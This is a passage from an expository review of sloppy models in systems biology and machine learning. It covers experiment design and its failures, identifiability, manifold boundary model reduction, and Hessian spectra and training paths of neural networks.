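All of these designs assume that the model has the right structure, an assumption that Apgar and colleagues state. White and colleagues tested what happens when it fails. To simulate a real cell more complicated than the model, they replaced the Michaelis–Menten formulas in the PC12 model with the underlying reactions, in which an enzyme and its substrate bind reversibly and then separate into enzyme and product. This raised the number of parameters from 48 to 70.

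White and colleagues made the comparison as favourable to the simpler model as they could. They first fitted the detailed model to data like those of Brown and colleagues. These data constrained the parameters so weakly that White and colleagues could choose values that made the Michaelis–Menten formula accurate to within 10% for every reaction. They then used the detailed model to simulate the five experiments that Apgar and colleagues had selected, added noise, and fitted the simpler, 48-parameter model to the results.

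The fit failed. With about 7,000 data points, a good model should have a total squared error of about 7,000, measured in units of the noise. The best fits typically had more than 100,000, and none had less than 96,000. White and colleagues summarise such failures with a number f, the size of the model's own error relative to the measurement noise. It follows from the squared error χ², the number of data points M and the number of parameters N:

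f = √(χ²/(M − N) − 1)

For the PC12 model, f was 3.7, which makes the effective error bars 3.8 times as wide. The expected 10% uncertainty in the constants grew to just under 40%, still much better than a factor of 50. But the predictions became useless, because error bars of 40% on either side cover almost the whole range that a protein's activity can take.

The eigenvalues of the detailed model explain the failure. Under the five chosen experiments, about 60 of its parameter combinations affected the data by more than the noise, and a model with 48 parameters can't reproduce 60 independent effects. The simpler model fitted the original experiments well because the details it left out hardly affected those data. The new experiments were chosen to measure the simpler model's sloppy combinations, but they were also sensitive to the missing details.

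White and colleagues found the same problem in real tissue. They exposed mice to two doses of radiation and counted the surviving groups of dividing cells in the gut. A six-parameter model of DNA repair fitted the first 19 experiments reasonably well and explained why a large dose followed by a small one has a different effect from the reverse order. Those experiments determined its parameters poorly, so the group searched 21,870 possible experiments and carried out nine new ones, along with seven repeats. With all 35 experiments in the fit, f rose from 0.76 ± 0.41 to 2.0 ± 0.33, and the model no longer predicted the effect of dose order.

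They suggest that many biological systems are sloppy in a deeper sense than any one model is. As modellers add more realistic detail, they add smaller and smaller eigenvalues with no gap between those that matter and those that don't. White and colleagues estimate how far an experimenter can go before the omitted details spoil the fit. An omitted combination with eigenvalue λ adds about λ to the squared error. If each eigenvalue is r times the one before and the smallest in the model is λ₀, the omitted ones together add λ₀r/(1 − r). To keep this below the contribution of the noise, which is about M − N, the experimenter needs

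λ₀ < (M − N)(1 − r)/r

Suppose there are 100 more data points than parameters. If each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, λ₀, the eigenvalue of the loosest combination, must stay below 900, so that combination has an uncertainty of at least 1/√900, or about 3%. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the minimum uncertainty is 10%. These figures are rough because they assume that the even spacing continues beyond the model, which nobody can check without a more complete model.

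Making a model less sloppy worsened its predictions in both of White and colleagues' tests, but the same kind of design improved predictions in the simulations of Hagen and colleagues. The difference is that Hagen and colleagues fitted a model with the correct structure. In one further case, they gave the simulated cell a weak reaction that the fitted model lacked. The model could fit the ordinary experiment and the first two chosen ones, but not the third. This early failure is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model is right. But a researcher who wants good predictions from an approximate model has reason to avoid experiments outside the conditions where the approximation works, if those conditions are known.

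### Sloppy or not, identifiable or not

Under the designed experiments, the PC12 model is sloppy yet identifiable, like the six models that Chis and colleagues examined. Yet Tönsing and colleagues complain that modellers sometimes use sloppiness as an excuse for poor parameter estimates. The cubic polynomial from the earlier section illustrates all four combinations of sloppy or not and identifiable or not. The rows of the table show the same curve written as a sum of powers of t and as a sum of Legendre polynomials. In the last column, the modeller has replaced the constant term with a sum of two parameters, a₁ + a₂.

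| | One constant term | Constant term written as a₁ + a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of t | Sloppy, identifiable. Eigenvalues 1.50, 0.169, 0.0067, 0.000097 | Sloppy, not identifiable. Four eigenvalues spanning more than a factor of 10,000, and one of 0 |
| Legendre polynomials | Not sloppy, identifiable. Eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1 | Not sloppy, not identifiable. Eigenvalues 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Four exact measurements determine a cubic, however it is written. No measurement can separate a₁ from a₂, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the curve unchanged. The zero eigenvalue makes the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest infinite, so a definition of sloppiness based on that ratio alone would count both models in the last column as sloppy, even though the even spread of eigenvalues distinguishes them.

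A model can also be identifiable except at special parameter values. Dufresne and colleagues give the example of someone who picks one of two biased coins, tosses it four times, records the number of heads, and repeats the procedure many times. The results normally determine how often each coin was picked, up to swapping the labels, unless both coins have the same bias.

Adding measurement times also has limits. Dufresne and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a large class of smooth models with r parameters, almost any choice of 2r + 1 measurement times is enough to distinguish all the parameter values that a continuous, noiseless record could. A model with 48 parameters would therefore need no more than 97 measurement times. Further measurements of the same experiment can only reduce the effects of noise.

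### Does sloppiness depend on how the model is written?

Both rows of the table describe exactly the same curves, yet only one is sloppy. This is the coordinate objection. The Legendre form of the cubic, scaled for times between 0 and 1, is

y(t) = c₀ + c₁√3(2t − 1) + c₂√5(6t² − 6t + 1) + c₃√7(20t³ − 30t² + 12t − 1)

The product of any two different terms' shapes integrates to 0 over the interval from 0 to 1, and the square of any shape integrates to 1. The Hessian therefore has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all four eigenvalues equal 1.

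The sloppiness now lies in the conversion between the two sets of coefficients. Lowering c₃ by only 0.01 changes the original coefficients (a, b, c, d) by (0.026, −0.317, 0.794, −0.529), which is almost exactly the sloppiest eigenvector found earlier, (0.03, −0.33, 0.79, −0.51). A step of length 1 in this direction in the original coefficients is therefore a step of about 0.01 in the new ones. The fitting error depends on the square of the step, so an eigenvalue of 1 in the new coefficients becomes about 0.0001 in the original ones.

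If the data determine each new coefficient to within 0.01, they determine a, b, c and d to within 0.04, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.53. Predictions are equally uncertain in both forms. The error is at most 0.04 between t = 0 and t = 1, and about 1.7 at t = 2.

The same applies to models other than polynomials. White and colleagues note that a suitable choice of parameterization can give a model's eigenvalues any positive values. Widely spread eigenvalues are therefore not, by themselves, evidence about the system.

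Using logarithms of rate constants as the parameters answers part of the objection. A change of units then only adds a constant to each parameter, and replacing a rate with a time constant only reverses the parameter's sign, so neither affects the eigenvalues. Mixing parameters, as the Legendre form does, still changes them.

One reply is that some parameters are more natural than others because something acts on them separately. Transtrum and colleagues observe that mutations affect individual genes and drugs target particular proteins. For predicting a drug's effect, the rate constants are the natural parameters, and it matters that the data constrain them poorly. No comparable process acts on the coefficient of t² alone. But even rate constants can be less basic than they look. In the two-step reaction that White and colleagues used, K equals (kᵣ + k)/k_f, where k_f and kᵣ are the rates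 of binding and unbinding. A mutation that changes k therefore also changes K, so it does not act on the two separately.

The other reply is that the widths of the model manifold do not depend on how the modeller writes the parameters. White and colleagues explain why this makes a small width stronger evidence than a small eigenvalue, which might only reflect a poor choice of units. If a width is much smaller than the noise, the corresponding parameter combination can change without limit and have no visible effect.

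This reply works for sums of exponentials and for reaction networks, because their manifolds have edges. It doesn't work for the cubic. If the cubic's coefficients can take any value, its manifold is flat and endless in all four directions and has no widths to compare, so its sloppiness does come from the way it is written. Where widths do exist, using them removes the objection about coordinates, but they still depend on what the experimenter measures and how precisely.

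Dufresne and colleagues offer what seems the clearest way to settle the matter. They define sloppiness by comparing two measures of distance between parameter values. One is how easily noisy data can tell the values apart. The other is a reference distance that the modeller must choose, which is usually, in effect, the straight-line distance in whatever parameters the model uses. Whether a model is sloppy therefore depends on the model, the experiment and the reference distance.

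### Separating the data from the prior, and aiming at predictions

Bayesian modellers can use the prior as a reference distance. The prior is the probability distribution they give each parameter's plausible values before fitting. The fit combines it with the data to produce a new distribution, the posterior. Either the data or the prior can tightly constrain a parameter, and the posterior alone doesn't show which did.

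Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations*, compute two matrices to separate the data's contribution from the prior's. The first is the inverse of the posterior's covariance matrix, and its stiffest direction is the parameter combination that the prior and the data together determine best. The second removes the prior's contribution, so its stiffest direction is the combination about which the data add the most information to the prior.

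Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues demonstrated this with the Michaelis–Menten formula, treating the amount of enzyme as unknown too. Five measurements with plenty of substrate determined only the product k[E], leaving K unconstrained. They then gave K a narrow prior centred far from its true value. The first matrix picked out K as the stiffest parameter because the prior had fixed it, though at the wrong value. The second picked out k[E], which the data had determined.

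In another test, all the measurements were made with little substrate, so the data determined only the ratio k[E]/K. The prior for [E] was narrow and accurate, while the prior for K was narrow but wrong. The stiff direction of the second matrix was now k alone, since the priors had already fixed [E] and K. This direction correctly shows where the information came from, but the estimate of k must be wrong by about the same factor as K for the ratio to fit the data. The group also applied the method to a 20-parameter model of foxes, rabbits, native mammals and pasture, and to a nine-parameter model of heart cells.

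Comparing the data with the prior also answers much of the coordinate objection. If a modeller rewrites the cubic in Legendre form and converts the prior too, the comparison gives the same eigenvalues. The result then depends on the prior rather than the coordinates, but a prior is at least an explicit claim that other researchers can dispute.

Experimenters can also design experiments for the prediction they need, instead of trying to determine all the parameters. White and colleagues recommend looking for measurements that depend on the same few parameter combinations as that prediction. In the enzyme example, the two measurements with little substrate give an error of 7% in the predicted speed at [S] = 0.015K, even though they leave K almost completely unknown. The pair that determines both constants gives an error of 10%. For a prediction at [S] = 100K, the second pair is better and the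 first is useless.

*Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* compares two ways of choosing experiments for a 12-parameter model of how cells form transport vesicles, using simulated data. One design aimed to reduce the uncertainty of the model's predicted time courses, and the other used the Fisher matrix to reduce the uncertainty of the parameters. The design aimed at predictions did better for both predictions and parameters, partly because the Fisher matrix describes the region around a single best fit, which in a sloppy model may be far from the truth. The result therefore reflects the different methods of calculating uncertainty as well as the different aims.

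Apgar and colleagues doubt that choosing experiments to improve a single prediction saves much work, since five experiments were enough to determine all the constants in their model, and a model with some constants still poorly determined may get other predictions wrong. But Hagen and colleagues found that the last few chosen experiments improved predictions less than the early ones, because few of the other experiments depended strongly on the constants that were hardest to determine.

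## Does a stiff combination reveal the mechanism?

Data can determine a stiff combination precisely and still leave a researcher unsure what it means. The eigenvectors of the surveyed cell models often mixed important parameters with unimportant ones, so the stiff eigenvectors did not reliably show which parameters mattered. Gutenkunst and colleagues doubted that eigenvectors could help anyone simplify a model, for example by using the sloppy ones to choose which parts to remove.

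Transtrum and Qiu (2014) point out two more difficulties in *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries*. An eigenvector describes small changes around one set of parameter values, but the important combination may be nonlinear, in which case the eigenvector differs from one good fit to the next. And even if a modeller finds an irrelevant combination, fixing its value leaves the equations as complicated as before.

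### Following a sloppy direction to the edge

Their solution, the manifold boundary approximation method, uses the edges of the model manifold, where parameters reach extreme values. If the manifold is thinner than the noise in some direction, a point on its edge gives almost the same predictions as a point inside. The model at the edge is simpler, so it can replace the original. The method removes one parameter at a time, in four steps:

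1. Compute the Fisher matrix at a good fit and find the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Set off in that direction along a geodesic, the straightest possible path on the manifold, until the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero. This marks an edge.
3. Work out which parameters are heading for zero or infinity, and take that limit in the equations. The new model has one parameter fewer.
4. Fit the new model to the original model's predictions, then start again.

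The Michaelis–Menten formula from the previous section, v = k[E][S]/(K + [S]), is small enough to follow the whole way. Suppose again that an experimenter measures the speed at 0.01K and 0.02K, each with a 10% error. In terms of (ln k, ln K), the sloppy eigenvector is (0.702, 0.712), so k and K rise together by nearly, but not exactly, the same factor. Along the geodesic both grow without bound, while k/K settles about 1.5% below its starting value. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by K shows what remains:

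v = (k/K)[E][S] / (1 + [S]/K) → (k/K)[E][S]

The stiff eigenvector starts as (0.712, −0.702), an uneven mixture, and ends as (0.707, −0.707), which corresponds exactly to the ratio k/K. The next table compares the two formulas, with speeds given as fractions of the enzyme's true top speed.

| Substrate | Full formula | Reduced formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01K (measured) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.02K (measured) | 0.0196 | 0.0197 |
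| K | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 100K | 0.99 | 98.5 |

The reduced formula is accurate at the concentrations the experimenter measured but badly wrong at high concentrations, because it no longer accounts for enzyme saturation.

In larger models, the sloppiest combination becomes simpler near the edge because the smallest eigenvalue drops towards zero while the others don't. Its eigenvector stops mixing with theirs and rotates until it contains only the parameters that take part in the limit. For a sum of exponentials with eight parameters, Transtrum and Qiu found that the sloppiest combination at first involved nearly all of them. At the edge it involved only one decay rate, which was going to zero. Physically, this means that one substance decays too slowly for the experiment to detect.

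Two terms of such a sum can also merge. In the earlier example with two decay rates, one path leads to a model that fits the data but wrongly gives both substances the same rate.

Transtrum and Qiu (2016), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, show that the Michaelis–Menten formula is an edge of the more detailed two-step model described earlier. One path, starting from a combination of all three rate constants, led to the limit in which binding and unbinding are infinitely fast and only their ratio matters. Michaelis and Menten derived the formula from this assumption. A path from another starting point led to irreversible binding, an approximation that Van Slyke and Cullen proposed soon after Michaelis and Menten's work. The method therefore derived by calculation two approximations that chemists had originally found by insight. Quinn and colleagues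 compare the method to separation of scales, one of the oldest ways of simplifying a model.

### The signalling model with 12 parameters

Transtrum and Qiu then applied the method to the PC12 model. Its equations already included the approximations modellers normally make, yet the method reduced it from 48 parameters to 12. The number of differential equations fell from 29 to 6, according to the 2015 review by Transtrum and colleagues. (Brown and colleagues had listed 28, and Transtrum and Qiu count 15 independent ones.) The reduced model fits the same data and makes the same predictions. It is no longer sloppy, and it has no eigenvalues below 1, the level at which the data leave a parameter combination uncertain by a factor of about 2.7.

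In some of the limits, as in the enzyme's, a reaction never saturates. In others, a reaction switches off, stays in equilibrium or always saturates. In a subtler kind, a protein's activity becomes vanishingly small while its effect on the next protein becomes very large, so only the product of the two matters.

One surviving parameter, φ, describes a chain of proteins that responds to NGF: C3G activates Rap1, which activates B-Raf, then Mek, then Erk. In the reduced model C3G acts on Erk directly, and φ is the strength of that effect. It combines seven of the original constants, which can be grouped like this:

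φ = (k₁/K₁) × k₂ × (K₃/k₃) × (K₄/k₄)

The constants k₁ and K₁ describe how Rap1 activates B-Raf, and k₂ is the rate at which B-Raf activates Mek. The constants k₃, K₃ and k₄, K₄ describe the reactions that switch off B-Raf and Mek. So φ is the strength of the activating steps divided by the strength of the deactivating ones. Doubling the rate at which B-Raf is switched off halves φ, and then doubling the rate at which B-Raf activates Mek restores it.

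The formula for φ is much easier to interpret than an eigenvector. It leaves out no smaller entries, unlike the ratio that Brown and colleagues read from their stiffest eigenvector. Biologists can change individual constants with a mutation or a drug, and the formula gives the effect on the whole chain. Transtrum and Qiu propose using it for such predictions but report no experiment that tests one.

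Transtrum and Qiu explain in the later paper that sending k and K to infinity means only that the predictions don't depend on their separate values as long as k/K is right. It doesn't mean that either constant is infinite in the cell. The data determine the 48 constants poorly, but the choice of starting values seems to matter little. Transtrum and Qiu reached the same reduced model from several parameter sets with equivalent predictions.

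### What the method costs and where it depends on choices

The result does depend heavily on which predictions the modeller wants to preserve. Transtrum and Qiu reduced the PC12 model for four different choices:

| Predictions to preserve | Parameters left |
|---|---|
| All proteins in the model | 18 |
| The proteins that Brown and colleagues had measured | 12 |
| Erk activity after EGF or NGF | 6 |
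| Erk activity after EGF alone | 4 |

The parameter φ matters only for the response to NGF, because EGF doesn't activate the C3G branch. With EGF alone, the network reduces to a small feedback loop in which Erk activates a protein that suppresses Erk. Two parameters are enough if the modeller needs only the rough shape of the response. One of them is formed by multiplying and dividing more than a dozen original constants and several protein concentrations. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, says that there is no general rule for choosing the predictions.

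A manifold also has more than one edge. Transtrum gives the example of a model with two substances, in which A promotes B and B suppresses A. At one edge, B stays scarce but acts very strongly on A, so the feedback remains. At the opposite edge, B immediately reaches its maximum and stays there, so it no longer responds to A and the feedback is lost. In Transtrum's experience, the choice of edge hardly affects the final result in models with many parameters, because successive reductions tend to reach the same corner of the manifold in a different order. The intermediate models could still be misleading about mechanism, though. *Model Boundary Approximation Method as a Unifying Framework for Balanced Truncation* (2019) also treats each edge as a different reduction, and notes that removing a parameter doesn't always remove an equation.

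The heaviest computation is recalculating the Fisher matrix along each path, which requires the sensitivity to every parameter each time. Transtrum reports success with models of hundreds of parameters. A person must also recognise each limit and work it out in the equations, which may restrict model size more than the computing does. Sometimes a path bends away in a strongly curved region and misses the edge, as happened twice to Transtrum and Qiu with the PC12 model. The method fails altogether when the manifold has no edges, as with the cubic polynomial whose coefficients can take any value.

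Whittaker, Wang and colleagues (2022) provide an independent test in *Ion channel model reduction using manifold boundaries*. They reduced a model of a potassium channel that helps reset the heart muscle after each beat. Eight reductions took the model from 15 parameters and five states, some open and some closed, to seven parameters and two states. They refitted the reduced models to recordings from a living cell, and the models predicted that cell's response to new voltage patterns nearly as well as the full model.

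From the fourth reduction onwards, the models also lost one of the two speeds at which the recordings show the channel closing. This hardly affected predictions for realistic heartbeats, but it would have misled someone who took the reduced model as a description of the molecule. Whittaker and colleagues are careful not to claim that their simpler structures are closer to the molecular reality.

### Finding formulas from simulations

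The boundary method needs equations that a person can manipulate. Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *The Degeneracy Distillery*, look for readable combinations using only simulated data and the parameters that produced them. They first train neural networks to estimate the Fisher matrix across the whole range of parameters. Another network then searches for new coordinates in which this matrix is as close as possible to the identity, so that each coordinate has a separate and equally strong effect on the data. (The Legendre form does this for the cubic.) Finally, a program searches for short formulas that reproduce the network's coordinates.

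They tested this on several problems where the right combination was already known. In a standard epidemic model, the ratio of the infection rate β to the recovery rate γ gives the number of people that one case infects at the start. The method returned a quantity proportional to β/(γ − 0.51), plus a constant. This resembles β/γ, but doubling both rates changes it while leaving β/γ unchanged. For the bending of light by matter in the universe, the formula implied a trade-off between two cosmological parameters with an exponent of about −0.55, whereas cosmologists conventionally use −0.5.

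In the test with an electric heater, the temperature depends only on the power, which is voltage times current, but the method found voltage plus current. In the simulations both quantities lay between 1 and 2, and over that range the sum is a fair substitute for the product. For example, a voltage of 1 with a current of 2 has the same sum as 1.5 with 1.5, and the powers are 2 and 2.25. Outside that range the substitute fails badly, since 0.1 and 2.9 also add up to 3 but give a power of only 0.29. Makinen and colleagues rightly present this as a success in reducing two parameters to one, but a reader who took the formula as the physical law would be mistaken.

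The formulas help with fitting. In one test, using the new coordinates cut the number of simulations needed by up to a factor of ten. The method is hard to use with more than about 100 parameters, and it doesn't work when good fits lie in several separate regions.

Programs that search for formulas often return ones with superfluous parts. Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, argue that how sensitive the data are to a part is not enough to decide whether to remove it. A stiff direction may be removable if the fit happens to lie near a simplifying edge, while a sloppy one may make a small but stable contribution. They therefore try each simplification, refit the formula and keep the change only if it still predicts well on data left out of the fit. This gave them much shorter formulas that were as accurate on new data, and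 often more accurate. If they are right, stiffness does not directly measure how essential a part of the model is.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Gelens and colleagues, a group of biologists and philosophers, make a more basic objection in *Simulating is not always understanding*. The insensitivity that helps a sloppy model predict well also makes a correct prediction weak evidence about most of its parameter combinations, so the prediction doesn't show that the reactions they describe operate in the cell. In the PC12 model, for example, removing the PI3K branch worsened the fit only modestly, so the original good fit was weak evidence about whether that branch mattered.

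Their example is the cell cycle in frog embryos. A protein called cyclin B accumulates and switches on an enzyme that starts cell division. The enzyme then triggers the destruction of cyclin B, and the cycle begins again. A group of other proteins makes the transition abrupt, like a switch. Gelens and colleagues compare two models of this system:

| | Detailed model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
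| The switch | Individual reactions among the proteins | A response curve measured in experiments |
| Variables | 5 | 2 |
| Free parameters | 13 | 3 |

Both models oscillate in much the same way. Gelens and colleagues looked for the rates of cyclin B production and destruction that give a cycle of 39 to 41 minutes. In the detailed model, across 5,000 random choices of the internal constants, a broad range of rates works because the constants can compensate for changes in the rates. The range is much narrower in the reduced model because the measured curve doesn't allow this compensation.

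The narrower range comes from the extra measurement, and further measurements could constrain the detailed model too. The reduced model explains how a switch, together with the production and destruction of cyclin B, produces a cycle, but not where the switch comes from. Gelens and colleagues recommend building models at several levels of detail and checking what each addition contributes, rather than concluding that simpler models are better.

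The comparison shows that researchers can't infer from a good simulation how much detail is necessary. It is weaker evidence for the claim that a good simulation can have the wrong mechanism, because both models contain the same switch.

### Is the combination itself the explanation?

Transtrum and colleagues would reply that we shouldn't be looking for the separate constants. Trying to infer every parameter of a cell, they argue, is like studying the mechanical and electrical properties of water molecules to predict a diffusion constant that anyone can measure directly. A model can be enlightening even if its microscopic details are wrong. For example, a model in which heat hops from place to place leads to the correct equation for how heat spreads. On this view, φ is the explanation of how C3G affects Erk, at the level where the question arises. Transtrum and Qiu go further and claim that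 the small feedback loop they derived for EGF reflects the reality of the biological system.

Transtrum and Qiu's own results show the limits of that claim. They examined two three-protein networks in which a stimulus raises the output and another protein then brings it back down. In one network the output drives this other protein, which is feedback, and in the other the stimulus drives it. Each network had 12 parameters, which the boundary method reduced to four, and the responses to a sudden, constant stimulus were statistically indistinguishable. Transtrum and Qiu conclude that "phenomenology alone cannot identify mechanisms", and that a researcher needs prior knowledge of the network's structure. This supports Gelens and colleagues' worry better than the cell-cycle example does, because here the mechanisms actually differ.

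Reducing the PC12 model was still informative. The full network contained loops of both kinds, and the reduction showed that feedback was responsible for the model's brief response to EGF. This would have been hard to see from the 48 constants. Whether it is also true of the cell depends on whether Brown and colleagues drew the network correctly, which the reduction can't test.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gelens and colleagues accept that researchers can understand a sloppy model by identifying the stiff combinations that control its behaviour. They also accept the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's argument that a minimal model can explain something without representing it in detail, provided one can show why the missing details make no difference.

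How much a combination explains therefore seems to depend on which details someone has shown to be irrelevant. For the hopping particles, the central limit theorem applies to every kind of independent jump with finite variance. The derivation of φ applies to different values of the constants within one network, but not to other networks, and a mistake about the mechanism would mean having the wrong network.

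Experiments on the parts could narrow that gap. If the chain is right, speeding up B-Raf's deactivation and its action on Mek by the same factor should not change C3G's effect on Erk. In the two three-protein networks, an experimenter could stop the output from acting on the protein that suppresses it. The feedback network's response would then no longer settle back, while the other network's response would not change.

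## Are trained neural networks sloppy?

Trained networks resemble sloppy models in that most eigenvalues of their Hessians are close to zero and a few are much larger. But a sloppy model's eigenvalues are also spread evenly over many powers of ten, and there is less evidence for that in networks. In addition, many of the flat directions in networks are flat for reasons that have nothing to do with the data.

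### A few large eigenvalues and many near zero

In 2016 and 2017, Sagun and colleagues computed the Hessian of networks small enough to make this practical. Their histograms of the eigenvalues showed a large bulk near zero and a few outliers. The number of outliers often equaled the number of classes the network had to tell apart, according to a summary in Papyan (2020), *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*.

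Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, estimated the whole Hessian spectrum throughout training for networks with up to tens of millions of parameters. Networks with large outlier eigenvalues trained slowly. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, pushed the outliers back into the bulk of the spectrum. The stiffness of the stiffest directions therefore depends partly on the network's design.

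Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same pattern in standard image classifiers and split the Hessian into the two parts described earlier. The outliers came from the part built from the predictions' sensitivities, and most of the bulk from the part that contains the remaining errors. In a network, a small Hessian eigenvalue is therefore a poor guide to how much the predictions change along its eigenvector.

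A histogram also can't show whether there is a real gap between the outliers and the bulk. Suppose a model has 48 eigenvalues, the largest equal to 1 and each of the others a third of the one before. If the bars are 0.01 wide, the five largest eigenvalues stand apart and the other 43 fall into the bar next to zero. This looks like a bulk with outliers, although the eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) plots one trained network's spectrum on logarithmic axes and reports exponential decay, as in a sloppy model. But the match between outliers and classes suggests that many classifiers have a gap.

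A shortage of data can't fully explain the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that the bulk persists when the examples far outnumber the parameters. Arjevani also proves that nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero in a very wide network with random weights, so training isn't needed to produce a bulk.

Arjevani traces the outliers to a hidden symmetry. For a three-layer network that sorts points into 15 clusters, a slightly altered, highly symmetric version of the problem has only 29 eigenvalues that stay well away from zero, and 14 of them are equal. Returning to the original problem breaks the symmetry and separates the equal eigenvalues into 14 distinct outliers, one fewer than the number of classes.

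### Many networks on nearly the same path

The Hessian describes small changes to a single network. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compares whole training runs. The team trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The configurations included six network designs, with 0.3 million to 44 million weights, and various training methods and random starting weights. The team saved each network at about 70 points during training, producing 151,407 models.

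Networks of different designs have different weights, so Mao and colleagues compared their predictions. Each model assigns ten probabilities to each of the 50,000 training photographs. The ten add up to 1, so only nine are independent, and each model's predictions are a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. They measured the distance between every pair of models and looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved these distances.

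A three-dimensional map scored 76%, where 100% means a perfect match, and a fifty-dimensional map scored 98%. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper by many of the same researchers, gives 71% for two dimensions. The contributions of successive dimensions shrink geometrically, like the widths of a hyper-ribbon. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a three-dimensional map scored 84%.

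Large networks followed nearly the same path as small ones of similar design but moved along it faster. The design affected the path most, and settings such as the learning rate had little effect. Within each of two broad families of designs, networks at the same stage of training were about 0.1 apart on average. On this scale, a network that gives all ten classes equal probability is 1.15 from the correct answers.

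The paths differed more on photographs outside the training set. Three dimensions scored 63% on these, and fifty scored 95%. By another measure, which adds up the errors in the individual distances, ten dimensions accounted for only 56%.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks share a path because they all start near equal probabilities, end near the correct answers, and learn the easy photographs before the hard ones. For three of the configurations, they built a similar map from only four reference points: the start, the correct answers, and two averages of models from early and late in training.

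When Mao and colleagues analysed networks of one configuration trained from different starting weights, a few dimensions could not describe the weights themselves. The share that the leading dimensions explained fell in proportion to the number of starting points. A simple path through predictions is therefore not evidence that training uses only a few directions in weight space.

### The task rather than limited flexibility

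The 2025 paper argues that limited flexibility, which explained the hyper-ribbons of smooth models, can't explain the networks' shared path. Large networks can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so the predictions they could make fill the whole space. Only the predictions they pass through during training lie close to a thin surface, which means the cause must lie in the task and the training.

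To find the cause, the researchers analysed a linear model with more weights than training examples. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. The input correlation matrix measures how similar each pair of examples is. Each training step multiplies the remaining error along the ith eigenvector of this matrix by 1 − αλᵢ, where α is the step size and λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

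The researchers call data sloppy if these eigenvalues decay geometrically, and they assume λᵢ = exp(−(i − 1)c), where c sets the rate of decay. The table shows how much of each component's original error remains when c = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Component | Eigenvalue | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 78% | 8% | 0% |
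| 6 | 0.0067 | 97% | 71% | 3% |
| 8 | 0.00091 | 99.5% | 96% | 63% |

Training ten times as long fits only two or three more components (about 2.3/c in general). At any time, the model has finished learning some components, is learning a few, and has barely started on the rest.

The number of dimensions needed to describe the training paths depends on the decay rate c, the size of the true weights relative to the random starting weights, and the number of steps. If the starting weights are small, all the models begin with nearly the same predictions and move towards the same targets. Once the true weights were about nine times as large as the starting ones, fewer than three dimensions captured 95% of the variation over a broad range of decay rates and numbers of steps.

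Models with larger starting weights start further apart. Longer training then lets these differences show up in more components, so the paths need more dimensions. But when the starting weights are small and the eigenvalues decay slowly, long training can reduce the number of dimensions, because all the models end up fitting the data well. Fast decay usually keeps the number of dimensions low in short runs, but the models fit the data poorly.

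This analysis seems relevant to deep networks because linear models trained on CIFAR-10 follow similar paths. A map computed from the linear models alone also preserves much of the distance structure among the deep networks. Real data often have the required correlations too. The researchers found eigenvalues spread over a very large range in photographs, bird sounds and text. But for text they used features computed by BERT, a trained language model, so some of that spread could come from BERT rather than the text.

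In the linear model, sloppy data lead to sloppy weights because the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are the λᵢ. But networks can also follow a low-dimensional path without sloppy data. In their earlier paper, Mao and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with and without a sloppy spectrum. When the networks started near equal probabilities, ten dimensions scored 87% in both cases. The common starting point therefore seems to matter at least as much as the correlations in the inputs.

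The theory also explains the path of a single design better than it explains why different designs follow the same path. The 2025 paper models different designs as kernel machines, which predict using a chosen measure of similarity between inputs. With M different measures, the guaranteed decay is M times slower. To explain why six designs share a path, we therefore still need to explain why their effective measures of similarity are so alike.

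A network's design alone can also make its eigenvalues unequal. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. They used perfectly balanced data, in which no input direction varies more than another. Suppose such a network has four layers of 10 by 10 weights and learns to pass on five independent signals. By their formula, 25 of its 400 eigenvalues equal 4, 50 equal 1, and the other 325 equal 0.

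The largest eigenvalues are four times the next ones because the network has four layers. Adjusting any of the four layers can make some changes to the overall calculation, and these effects add up when all four change together, while other changes are possible through only one layer. A factor of four is tiny compared with the range of a sloppy spectrum, so depth alone can't explain the large spreads in real networks. The 325 zeros show that most directions can be exactly flat even with ideal data.

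### Three reasons for a flat direction

Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking*, separate different kinds of flat direction in a model with four weights:

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

The task has two features, for which the products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ should be 1.2 and 0.8. Because of a symmetry in the architecture, doubling a₁ and halving b₁ leaves every prediction unchanged, whatever the task. The separate values of a₁ and b₁ are therefore structurally unidentifiable, like the mass of the damped spring.

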